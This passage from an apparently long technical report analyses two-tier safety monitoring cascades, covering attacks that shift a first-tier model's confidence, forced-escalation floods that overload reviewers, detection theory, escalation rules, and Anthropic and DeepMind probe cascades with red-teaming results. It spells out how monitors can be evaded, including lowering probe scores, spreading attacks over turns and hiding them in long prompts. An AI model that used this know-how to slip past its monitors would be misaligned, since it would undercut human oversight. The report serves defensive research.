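Token probabilities were not a reliable backup. With the simplest prompt on StrategyQA, one kind of change lowered Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence from 43.2% to 20.3%. Its token-probability confidence rose from 92.3% to 95.7%, even though 71.5% of its originally correct answers changed. Confidence in one's own answer to a true-or-false question should not be below 50%, so the model may have misinterpreted the request for a confidence figure. The rise in token-probability confidence doesn't depend on how it interpreted that request, and it is the most worrying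 pattern for monitoring.

In one of the study's tests, the researchers raised stated confidence substantially by adding short remarks about confidence to the questions. One remark raised GPT-3.5's average confidence by 28.3 points, to 97.4%, when the model rated each reasoning step. The same remark raised it by only 1.2 points when placed in the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions. An attacker usually controls the text that a monitor reads but not the operator's instructions, so the remark had more effect in the place an attacker can usually reach.

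The remark raised GPT-3.5's confidence by only 5.4 points with the simplest prompt, because its confidence was already close to 100%. The small models Cacioli tested also usually reported confidence near the top of the scale. An attacker who can get such a model to write "harmless" will often get high confidence without doing anything more.

### Defences that failed

Obadinma and Zhu tested four existing defences against their more natural-sounding attack texts. A filter for improbable wording and a screening tool called LLM-Guard each let most of the attacked inputs through in most settings.

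Of the other two defences, one rewords the input and the other runs the model on several randomly altered copies of it. Neither did much to undo the attack on Llama-3-8B. Rewording also changed the model's stated confidence on 34% to 92% of the questions that had not been attacked, and random alteration did so on 72% to 100%. Some changes were small, but the average shifted by as much as 25 points. An operator who added either defence would have to set the escalation threshold again, and confidence might rank the answers less well, making the threshold less useful.

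Changing how the model reports confidence didn't solve the problem either. When models expressed confidence in words, using a scale with seven levels, it fell by about 6 points on average on TruthfulQA. When they rated their own answers in a separate step, without being told the answers were theirs, confidence fell by an average of 8.6 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.8 for GPT-3.5. The researchers considered these drops comparable to those seen with the other methods.

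### Forcing a cascade to escalate

Attacks that lower confidence can be far more effective when the attacker can alter an image. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two cascades that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. Each paired a small model with a large one, from the Gemma 4 family in one cascade and the Qwen3-VL family in the other. Both used the uncertainty rule with a fixed confidence threshold.

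The study used three measures of confidence: the probability of the answer token, the typical probability of the tokens in the whole reply (the inverse of its perplexity), and the overlap in wording between five sampled replies. These are the averages on MMMU, a set of university-level questions:

| Small model | Confidence measure | Ordinary images | Manipulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Answer probability | 0.87 | 0.04 |
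| Gemma | Inverse perplexity | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Gemma | Agreement between samples | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Qwen | Answer probability | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Qwen | Inverse perplexity | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | Agreement between samples | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The attacker did not need to know which confidence measure or threshold the cascade used, but did need access to the internals of the small model, or of a similar one, while preparing the attack. In most settings, the cascades escalated nearly all the manipulated questions, even at thresholds where they escalated only a small share of ordinary ones. A manipulation prepared on one question set also worked on the two others. Compressing the images, adding noise and reducing the number of colours did not restore normal behaviour, although compression helped somewhat.

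The images were still clear enough for the large model to answer the questions, so the attacker got better answers at the provider's expense. When the threshold was set to escalate 10% of ordinary questions, the attack raised the Gemma cascade's accuracy on MMMU from 40.2% to 55.1%.

In a safety monitor, the same kind of attack could use up the capacity of the second tier. Suppose a monitor receives 100,000 inputs a day and escalates 5% of them, and its second tier can review 6,000. An attacker then sends 6,000 harmless inputs that the first tier escalates every time. Total traffic has grown by only 6%, but the second tier now faces 11,000 inputs. If it picks which ones to review at random, it reaches about 55%:

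$$\frac{6{,}000}{11{,}000} \approx 0.55$$

About 45% of the real attacks that the first tier correctly escalated would then get no review. The operator could block everything the second tier doesn't reach, but this would also block thousands of harmless inputs. Delaying unreviewed inputs instead would make ordinary users wait. Adjusting the threshold to escalate fewer inputs would reduce the workload, but some real attacks would no longer reach the second tier. When the second tier is a model, the operator can buy more capacity, so the damage is mostly financial. Human reviewers are harder to add at short notice. Limiting how many escalations one account can cause would help, unless the attacker has many accounts.

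This harm to monitors is an inference, since Liu, Zeng and colleagues studied question answering and did not measure stated confidence. Their attack also relies on images. An attacker can adjust a picture's colours in tiny steps but has to change text a character or a word at a time. The text attacks on stated confidence produced much smaller falls on average. A first tier that reads only text may therefore be harder to manipulate in this way.

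### The earlier lesson from image classifiers

Researchers had manipulated the confidence of image classifiers before anyone built such cascades. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made tiny changes to pictures that lowered networks' confidence in correct classifications and raised it in incorrect ones. The predicted labels stayed the same, so accuracy did too, and an operator who monitored only accuracy would have seen nothing unusual.

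To measure the damage, the study used the area under the risk-coverage curve. This is the average error rate on the answers a classifier keeps, taken over all possible thresholds. Under a random ranking, it would roughly equal the overall error rate, and a useful ranking makes it much lower. These are the results for the largest changes in a setting where the attacker had no access to the networks' internals:

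| Network | Overall error rate | Average error on kept answers, before | Average error on kept answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 45.7% |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9% | 6.7% | 36.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 31.8% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| VGG16 | 26.5% | 8.1% | 29.8% |

After the attack, confidence ranked all five networks' predictions worse than random, so an operator would have done better to ignore it. When the attack had full access to EfficientNetB0, nearly all of the network's 20% most confident predictions were wrong. Since the network was wrong on 22.3% of the pictures overall, this was close to the worst possible ranking.

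Other ways of measuring confidence were also vulnerable. Averaging the predictions of five networks gave some protection, but attacks still raised the average error on kept answers from 6.4% to as much as 38.1%. In one version of SelectiveNet, a type of network trained to decide when to answer, attacks raised the error rate from 0.12% to 7.96% on the answers it should have kept.

The attacker needs the correct label, or a good guess at it, to know whether to raise or lower the confidence on each picture. Galil and El-Yaniv consider this a weakness for large-scale attacks. It would hinder an attacker much less in safety screening, because people who write harmful requests know the requests are harmful. But such an attacker normally controls only their own requests and can't lower the first tier's confidence on everyone else's. Reversing the whole ranking would therefore be difficult, although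 an attacker needs the first tier to confidently miss only a few harmful requests.

### Why detecting manipulation is hard

Making the first tier unsure enough to escalate the manipulated inputs it misreads is much harder than it seems. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting such inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

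The proof compares a classifier, which must always give a label, with a detector, which may also reject an input. In a cascade, rejecting corresponds to escalating. Let *x* be an original input and ε the largest change the attacker can make, measured by a distance *d*. The detector succeeds on *x* if it labels *x* correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every input within distance ε of *x*. Rejecting the unchanged *x* counts as a failure, because otherwise a detector could succeed by rejecting everything.

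Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that withstands changes half as large. Suppose the attacker changes *x* into *x̂*, at a distance of at most ε/2. The new classifier first runs the detector on *x̂* and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector doesn't reject, and uses that label instead. The search always finds something, because *x* itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any other input *x′* that it finds must also be close to *x*:

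$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector succeeds on everything within ε of *x*, so if it gives *x′* a label, the label is correct. The new classifier therefore fails on at most the same share of inputs as the detector. Conversely, a similar argument turns a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 into a detector that withstands changes of size ε. If we ignore the computation required, the option to reject doubles the size of the change that a system can withstand.

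The theorem can be used to check claims about detectors. One published detector of manipulated photographs misclassified 5% of ordinary pictures, missed at most 19% of manipulated ones and wrongly rejected at most 20% of ordinary ones. Even if these failures never overlapped, it would succeed on at least 56% of pictures. The theorem implies that a classifier could then succeed on 56% of pictures against changes half as large, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of succeeded on only 10%. For 12 of the 14 published detectors in the study, the theorem implied a classifier far better than any then known.

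Tramèr argues that the detectors' results were probably overstated, and later attacks broke many of the detectors. Most of the original tests used a fixed set of attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Confidence thresholds tested only on public attack collections deserve the same suspicion.

The theorem does not rule out a fast detector, even if no fast classifier of equal strength exists. The classifier it constructs may have to search an enormous number of inputs, which would make it too slow to use. Tramèr doubts that extra computation alone would produce such a strong classifier, but this judgement is based on experience with image classifiers, not on the proof.

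The assumptions also fit some monitors better than others. They require the attacker to start from an original input and stay within a fixed distance of it, whereas someone writing a harmful request can phrase it from scratch. How to measure the distance between two texts with the same meaning is also unclear. The escalation budget matters too. Under the theorem, escalating an ordinary input counts as a failure, so a first tier that escalates half of all ordinary inputs fails on at least half of them. Even if it caught every manipulated input, the classifier built from it could be wrong half the time. Such a first tier would be consistent with what is known about classifiers, but few operators could afford to escalate that many inputs.

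The theorem applies most naturally to the uncertainty rule, under which the first tier can block, pass or escalate an input. Under the suspicion rule, the first tier can only pass or escalate, with no separate "unsure" outcome. An attack succeeds at this stage if the first tier passes it. Choosing between two outcomes is an ordinary classification problem, so the suspicion rule still needs a classifier that withstands manipulation, which is difficult to build.

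### A direct test for safety screening

The experiments on stated confidence, image cascades and image classifiers measured manipulated confidence directly, but none of them involved a safety monitor. A direct test would use a small model that labels requests as harmful or harmless and states its confidence. Researchers would set the confidence threshold so that a fixed share of ordinary traffic, such as 5%, is escalated. They would then measure the share of harmful requests escalated before and after attackers adapt the requests to the small model. They would also have to check that the adapted requests are still harmful.

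Recording the first tier's confidence on each missed attack would matter as much as measuring recall. If its confidence on the adapted attacks was only just high enough to avoid escalation, the operator could catch many of them by moving the threshold slightly. If it called them harmless with 95% confidence, as it does with most ordinary requests, no threshold could catch them without also escalating most ordinary requests. Recording token probabilities in the same runs would show whether an attack on stated confidence also works on token probabilities, or whether a disagreement between the two scores could be a reason to escalate.

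## What a confident first-tier mistake does to the whole system

The second tier never receives an attack that the first tier confidently labels harmless, so a cascade can miss most attacks even if its second tier is excellent.

### The most a cascade can catch

Under the suspicion rule, the first tier can only pass an input or escalate it. Let *e* be the escalation recall and *s* the share of escalated harmful inputs that the second tier catches. The share of all harmful inputs that the system catches is then

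$$R = e \times s \le e$$

because *s* can't be greater than 1. Under the uncertainty rule, the first tier also blocks some harmful inputs itself. If it blocks a share *b*, the system catches *b* + *e* × *s*, which is at most *b* + *e*. The rest are confident misses.

Suppose a monitor that uses the suspicion rule checks 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The first tier escalates 5% of the harmless ones, and the second tier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives.

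| Escalation recall | Harmful exchanges escalated | Harmless exchanges escalated | Harmful exchanges caught | Caught with a perfect second tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 49,995 | 85.5 | 90 |
| 10% | 10 | 49,995 | 9.5 | 10 |

With an escalation recall of 10%, making the second tier perfect would catch only 0.5 more exchanges on average, while raising escalation recall to 15% would catch 4.75 more.

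An operator could easily overlook a fall in escalation recall from 90% to 10%. The second tier would receive 50,005 exchanges instead of 50,085. If each harmless exchange has an independent 5% chance of escalation, the total has a standard deviation of about 218, so a drop of 80 would not stand out. The second tier would still catch 95% of the harmful exchanges it received, so testing it alone would show no problem. The second tier would confirm fewer attacks, but that would also happen if fewer people were attacking.

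The value of *s* has to be measured on the inputs that the second tier actually receives. Suppose the second tier would catch 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges if it saw them all. With an escalation recall of 90%, it sees only 90 of them. The cascade catches all 90 if the five that the second tier would miss are never escalated, but only 85 if all five are escalated. Multiplying escalation recall by a benchmark score for the second tier gives 85.5, which is only an estimate within this range. An attacker can also lower *s* by forcing enough escalations to overload the second tier.

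### When escalation is worth its cost

The bound limits what a cascade can catch but doesn't determine which inputs to escalate. Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the best rule for choosing them. Let η₁ and η₂ be the chances that the first and second models, respectively, are right about a particular input, and let *c* be the cost of calling the second model, measured in errors. A cost of 0.05 means that the operator would pay for 20 calls to avoid one error.

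Keeping the first model's answer has an expected loss of 1 − η₁. Escalating has an expected loss of 1 − η₂ + *c*. Escalation is therefore the better choice when

$$\eta_2 - \eta_1 > c$$

The same rule works with a fixed budget. The operator escalates the inputs with the largest gains, η₂ − η₁, until the budget runs out. These invented inputs show how the choice can differ from one based on the first model's confidence:

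| Input | First model's chance of being right | Second model's chance of being right | Gain from escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

An operator who can escalate only twice should escalate A and C. A confidence rule escalates A and B, because the first model's confidence is lowest on those, but the second model is hardly better than the first on B.

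Confidence alone works as well as the best rule if the gain from using the second model rises as the first model's confidence falls. The simplest case is a second model that is equally reliable on every input, such as a nearly perfect one. The gain is then a constant minus η₁, the first model's chance of being right, so it is largest where confidence is lowest, provided that confidence ranks inputs by η₁.

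Jitkrittum and colleagues showed three ways the confidence rule can fail with image classifiers. In one experiment, the second classifier had trained on every available picture of a dog but few other pictures. The rule sent it difficult pictures of other things, which it classified badly. In another, some classes had random labels in the training data. Both classifiers did poorly on those classes, so escalating those pictures wasted the budget. In the third, the training data had 500 pictures of each common class and 50 of each rare one, but the test data had equal numbers of each. The larger classifier did better on the rare classes, and the rule didn't account for this.

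In all three settings, a small network that used the first classifier's output to predict the gain made better choices than a rule based on confidence. It had little advantage when both classifiers had ordinary training, and in one test it fitted its training data so closely that it did badly on new pictures.

The basic rule treats all errors alike, but in a monitor a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm. The same reasoning works with unequal costs. Take an input that the first tier would otherwise pass, and let *p* be its true probability of being harmful. The second tier catches a harmful input with probability *r* and wrongly blocks a harmless one with probability *f*. If a missed attack costs *M* and a wrongful block costs *F*, escalation pays when

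$$p\,r\,M - (1-p)\,f\,F > c$$

Suppose a review carries a loss of 1 unit, a wrongful block 20 and a missed attack 10,000, with *r* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.01. Escalation then reduces the expected loss whenever *p* is above about 0.00013, or one in 7,900. A first tier that gives an input a 99.9% probability of being harmless should still escalate it if that figure is accurate and the second tier has the capacity.

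All these formulas use true probabilities, but in a confident miss the first model's estimate is badly wrong. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the loss from a wrong escalation decision is the absolute difference between the gain from escalating and its cost. Escalating input B by mistake, for a gain of 0.02 at a cost of 0.05, loses only 0.03. If the first model always gets an attack wrong and the second gets it right 95% of the time, failing to escalate it loses 0.90 at the same cost, however confident the first model was.

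### Errors that both tiers share

*Is Escalation Worth It?* tested when escalation is worthwhile for language models, using eight models, five sets of questions and nine scores for deciding what to escalate. Cascades of up to two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

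The study also derives a formula for how much a score improves on escalating the same number of inputs at random. For two models, the average gain over all possible escalation rates is

$$G = a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two models' accuracies, and *A*₁ is the error-detection AUROC of the first model's confidence. *A*₂ measures how well that confidence predicts whether the *second* model will be right. A high *A*₂ reduces the gain because the inputs the first model is unsure about are then also the ones the second model gets wrong.

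Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time, the second is right 80% of the time, and *A*₁ is 0.8. If the first model's confidence doesn't predict the second model's errors (*A*₂ = 0.5), the average gain is 7.2 percentage points. It falls to 4.0 points if *A*₂ is 0.7 and to 0.8 points if *A*₂ is 0.9.

To test this, the study simulated confidence scores that all had an error-detection AUROC of 0.9. Some reflected only the current model's own errors, while others mostly reflected how hard a question was for all the models. The results below are for the first model in cascades of up to three:

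| Questions | *A*₂, own errors only | Gain over random, own errors only | *A*₂, mostly shared difficulty | Gain over random, mostly shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 | 4.5 points | 0.89 | 1.4 points |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 5.7 points | 0.91 | 2.0 points |
| MATH | 0.67 | 3.9 points | 0.93 | −1.1 points |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 | 3.2 points | 0.79 | −1.8 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 | 5.3 points | 0.89 | −0.1 points |

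On three of the five sets, a score that detected the first model's errors very well was slightly worse than random at choosing what to escalate. An operator therefore can't judge an escalation score by its error-detection AUROC alone and has to test it together with the second tier.

Safety classifiers can share many errors too. One of Lee and colleagues' test sets contains 282 harmful chatbot responses. Their published rates imply that the small guard model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, caught about 187 and missed about 95. Even if it had escalated every miss, the larger Llama-Guard-3-8B would have caught only about 22 of them. The two models belong to the same family, which may explain part of the overlap.

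Escalation can also lose attacks that the first tier caught. The larger model raised far fewer false alarms than the small one but found only about 175 harmful responses. When Lee and colleagues escalated high-entropy inputs and let the larger model's verdict replace the small one's, the cascade caught about 178, nine fewer than the small model alone. False alarms fell from about 89 to 38. The cascade had a higher F1 score, but an operator who mainly wanted to catch attacks would have done better without the second tier.

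### The extra error from deciding early

A cascade and its strong model give the same answer whenever the cascade escalates, so they can differ only on inputs that a weaker model settles. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, turn this into an exact formula. If *Sᵢ* is the event that the cascade stops at model *i*, and *l* is the last and strongest model, the difference between the cascade's error rate and the strong model's is

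$$\sum_{i=1}^{l-1} P(S_i)\,\bigl[P(\text{model } i \text{ wrong} \mid S_i) - P(\text{model } l \text{ wrong} \mid S_i)\bigr]$$

With two tiers, the sum has one term. If the weak model answers 80% of inputs without escalating and is wrong on 5% of those, while the strong model would be wrong on 3% of the same inputs, the cascade's error rate is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 percentage points higher than the strong model's alone.

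Manipulated inputs can increase the extra error by making the weak model settle more of them, or by widening its disadvantage relative to the strong model on those it settles. Both can happen at once, and the strong model can't compensate for either.

The formula also relates the bound on escalation recall to the error that a cascade adds compared with having the second tier check everything. Under the suspicion rule, the first tier is wrong about every harmful input that it settles. With an escalation recall of 10%, it settles 90% of harmful inputs. If the second tier would have missed 5% of those, the cascade's extra error on harmful inputs is 0.90 × (1 − 0.05), or 85.5 percentage points. This matches the worked example, where the cascade catches 9.5 harmful exchanges and the second tier would catch 95 if it checked everything.

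In one of Sun and colleagues' tests on ordinary text classification, manipulated inputs cut a cascade's accuracy from 78% to 21%, while the strong model's accuracy when used alone fell only from 76% to 63%. The cascade went from 2 points more accurate than the strong model to 42 points less accurate. It can do worse than the strong model only on inputs that the weak model answers without escalating, so these must have made up at least 42% of the manipulated inputs. A separate module chose what to escalate, so the result is evidence about the risk of accepting the weak model's answers, not about its stated confidence.

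Sun and colleagues argue that a cascade generally makes more errors than its strongest model even when nobody is attacking it. Their proof assumes that the strong model is at least as accurate as the weaker models on the inputs those models settle. The negative figure on ordinary inputs means that this cascade was slightly more accurate than its strong model, so the weak model must have been more accurate than the strong one on the inputs it settled.

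### Why two guarantees do not add up to one

Testing or certifying each tier separately doesn't solve the problem. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, using image classifiers that can certify their own answers. A certificate guarantees that changing the picture by less than a certain amount won't change the classifier's answer. The cascades ran several such classifiers in a fixed order, returned the first certified answer, and treated its certificate as a guarantee for the whole cascade.

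Mangal and colleagues prove that this guarantee can fail even when every individual certificate is valid. Suppose the first classifier can't certify an answer for a picture, and the second certifies "cat". For a slightly altered version of the picture, the first classifier certifies "dog", so the cascade stops there and its answer changes to "dog" despite the certificate. Both classifiers' certificates still hold, because the second would have answered "cat" again and the first had certified nothing about the original picture. The second classifier's certificate covered its own answer, but not whether the cascade would use it.

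The effect was severe in some tests. One cascade for classifying handwritten digits gave correct, supposedly certified answers on 96.3% of the test images, but its accuracy under attack was 11.2%. The best single classifier in that cascade gave correct answers with valid certificates on 95.5% of them.

The paper describes cascades as almost always less robust than their best single member, but its results are more mixed. Accuracy under attack was lower than the best single classifier's certified accuracy in seven of the 15 cascades, all for handwritten digits. It was higher in the other eight, including all seven for small colour photographs, though a stronger attack might have reduced it further.

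These cascades used certificates instead of confidence scores to decide when to stop, but a safety monitor has a similar weakness. Even if the second tier reliably recognises altered versions of an attack, the first tier may label one of them harmless. Under the suspicion rule, a guarantee for the whole system therefore has to show that the first tier escalates every altered version and the second tier flags it.

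Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting as an alternative. The system certifies an answer only if the certified votes for it outweigh the certified votes for any other answer plus all the uncertified votes. The resulting guarantee is valid, but every classifier has to run on every input, so a monitor that used this method would lose the savings that make a cascade attractive.

### What to compare a cascade with

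It is often fairer to compare a cascade with other ways of spending the same money than with having the strong model check everything, which few operators can afford. If the alternative is no strong review at all, even a cascade with an escalation recall of 10% catches some attacks that would otherwise get through.

An alternative is to pick exchanges for strong review at random. In the worked example, the second tier reviews about 5% of all exchanges. A random 5% would contain five harmful exchanges on average, of which the second tier would catch 4.75. The cascade catches twice as many when escalation recall is 10% and 18 times as many when it is 90%. It does worse than random review only if the first tier escalates harmful exchanges less often than ordinary ones.

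In Biswas's tests, ProtectAI-v2 flagged harmless documents more often than injections without harmful content, so reviewing the same number of documents at random would have caught more of those injections.

The other alternative is a single mid-sized monitor that checks everything. If the first tier costs almost nothing and the second tier reviews 5% of traffic, the same budget pays for a monitor that costs a twentieth as much per input as the second tier. Suppose this monitor catches 60% of harmful inputs with no more wrongful blocks than the cascade. The cascade catches more if *e* × 0.95 is above 0.60, which requires an escalation recall (*e*) of more than about 63%. The cascade catches 85.5% of harmful inputs if its escalation recall is 90%, and 9.5% if it is 10%.

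On ordinary inputs, the evidence mostly favours cascades. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) combined a probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B with language-model monitors of various sizes to find conversations in which a chatbot's actions or answers could have serious consequences. The combination usually ranked conversations better than the language model alone with the same amount of computation, or equally well with a half to a third as much. For example, having a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor check only the 40% of conversations the probe was least certain about worked as well as having it check all of them.

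Even monitors that were worse than the probe on their own improved the combined result, which suggests that they and the probe made different kinds of errors. The exception was the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Adding the probe reduced the compute needed but didn't improve on that monitor's best performance.

The probe would have been a poor monitor by itself. At a 1% false-positive rate, it found 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model found 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first filter, where a much higher false-positive rate is acceptable.

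Their escalation rule would need to change for real traffic, however. It escalated the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was a reasonable place to look for doubtful cases. If only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the median score would belong to a typical harmless conversation, and the rule would send the most ordinary traffic to the second tier.

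Kramár and colleagues report an even larger saving for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Under Sun and colleagues' formula, a cascade can have a lower error than the language model alone only if the probe makes fewer errors on the inputs it settles than the language model would have.

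The comparison is less certain when attackers adapt. Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. A mid-sized monitor is also vulnerable to these attacks, so its 60% in the example could fall. An operator choosing between the two designs for a hostile setting would have to let attackers adapt to each and compare how many harmful inputs each still catches at the same cost.

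## How working monitoring cascades choose what to escalate

In eight monitoring cascades published between 2024 and 2026, the first tier is a classifier trained on labelled examples. None has a model report its own confidence. The cascades differ in how they use the classifier's output, how much they escalate and whether anyone tried to evade them.

### Anthropic's route to a cheap first tier

In June 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons without running a large separate classifier on every prompt. Their cheapest option was a linear probe on the activations of the protected model. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest language model in the comparison, because a short dangerous passage hardly affects the average of a long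 prompt. A better version scored every token, kept a running average and used its highest value. It performed between two classifiers that cost 2% and 9% as much to run as the protected model, at an estimated cost of 0.1%. (Anthropic keeps the real costs confidential, so these figures are illustrative.)

The researchers then put the probe in front of their largest classifier and used the suspicion rule to decide what to escalate. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of running the two tiers on one input and *f* is the share of harmless inputs escalated, the average cost is

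$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

The cascade cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. At some thresholds, it did slightly better than the large classifier alone, apparently because the probe removed more of that classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections.

Cunningham and colleagues warned that this result might not hold against attackers. Some of their test attacks came from people who had attacked other Claude models and knew nothing about the probe. The probe might also be easier to attack than a separate classifier, because it is part of the model under attack.

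The first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) used a language model, not a probe, as its first tier. This model was about a third the size of the second tier. The researchers set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests by red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. At that threshold, the first tier escalated about 10% of traffic.

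The cost formula shows why this design was still expensive. If the second tier costs 1 unit per input, the first costs about 0.33, and the total is

$$C = 0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$$

The first tier accounts for 77% of the 0.43 units of compute, so escalating less would have saved little. The production version replaced the small language model in that tier with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and escalated 5.5% of traffic. It therefore uses about 0.055 units, an eighth as much, which matches the saving in the paper.

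Refusing everything the probe flagged would have blocked about 110 times as much traffic as the whole system flagged for refusal. Scientists would probably have been affected most, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The paper compares four systems. It counts an attack as high-risk if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

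| System | Relative computing cost | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk attacks found | High-risk attacks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model first | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
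| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the single classifier, but not all of the saving comes from cascading. A newer, more efficient second-tier classifier would have cut the cost to a third by itself.

The improvement in refusals is also smaller than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for an earlier system. Their own version of that earlier design had a rate of 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

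### How the probe's score affects the final decision

The production probe updates its score with every token Claude writes. In training, Anthropic averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word could not get a whole reply flagged, and gave the most weight to the passages with the highest scores. The probe can therefore give a low score to the harmless opening of a reply that later becomes harmful. To avoid the second tier, an attacker has to keep the running score below the threshold for the entire reply.

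The probe's score also counts after escalation. The system combines the logits of the two tiers:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a harm probability of 5%, just high enough to escalate it, and the second tier gives it 90%. The logits are −2.94 and 2.20, so the final logit is −0.63, a harm probability of about 35%. If the system blocked everything above 50%, this exchange would pass, although the second tier alone would have blocked it. An attacker who lowers the probe's score therefore makes the exchange less likely to be escalated and, if it is escalated, less likely to be blocked.

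Anthropic combines the scores because the two tiers make different mistakes. On about 7,000 saved red-teaming exchanges, the rankings from the probe and the second-tier classifier were less similar than those from two language-model classifiers. Averaging the scores from the probe and the second-tier classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. Anthropic chose the best weights using the same exchanges, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

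### What the red-teaming established

Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for successful attacks on the production system. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to develop. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

This was the lowest discovery rate of the four systems, but one success is too few to show that the probe made the system safer. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce λ = 1.74 high-risk attacks on average. If attempts are independent, the chance of finding one or none is

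$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = e^{-1.74} \times 2.74 \approx 48\%$$

Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The result is also compatible with a true rate more than twice that of the earlier cascade. Red-teamers refine what works, so their attempts aren't really independent and the uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest. Anthropic also changed the protected model, half of the questions and the rewards over the course of the four tests.

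The failure to find a universal jailbreak is also weak evidence. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The tests show that a first tier that uses very little compute can be part of a system that resists skilled, paid attackers for many hours. None of the six cascades from other papers has comparable evidence.

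### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues suggested two improvements to their simple cascade: including the first tier's score in the final decision, as Anthropic's production system does, and switching to the uncertainty rule. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the uncertainty rule in January 2026, with a probe as the first tier and a Gemini model as the second.

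A step-by-step procedure sets the edges of the uncertainty band. It sorts a validation sample by probe score and starts by escalating every input to Gemini. At each step, it returns some inputs to the probe, which classifies them as harmless if they come from the bottom of the ranking and harmful if they come from the top. The procedure takes them from whichever end adds less error per call to Gemini avoided. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where Gemini is wrong. The paper gives the share of inputs escalated at the lowest-error setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

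The edges can reflect only the attacks in the validation sample, which contained only short prompts. The researchers therefore tested how well the probes worked on other kinds of input. The simple probe in the table averages over the whole prompt. The selected probe computes a weighted average in each window of ten tokens and uses the highest.

| Error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
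|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automatically rewritten attacks missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short cybersecurity questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

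The simple probe missed almost all attacks in long prompts, for the same reason that Anthropic's averaging probe did badly. A better way of combining token scores fixed this without training on long prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe still missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and more than two fifths of the rewritten attacks.

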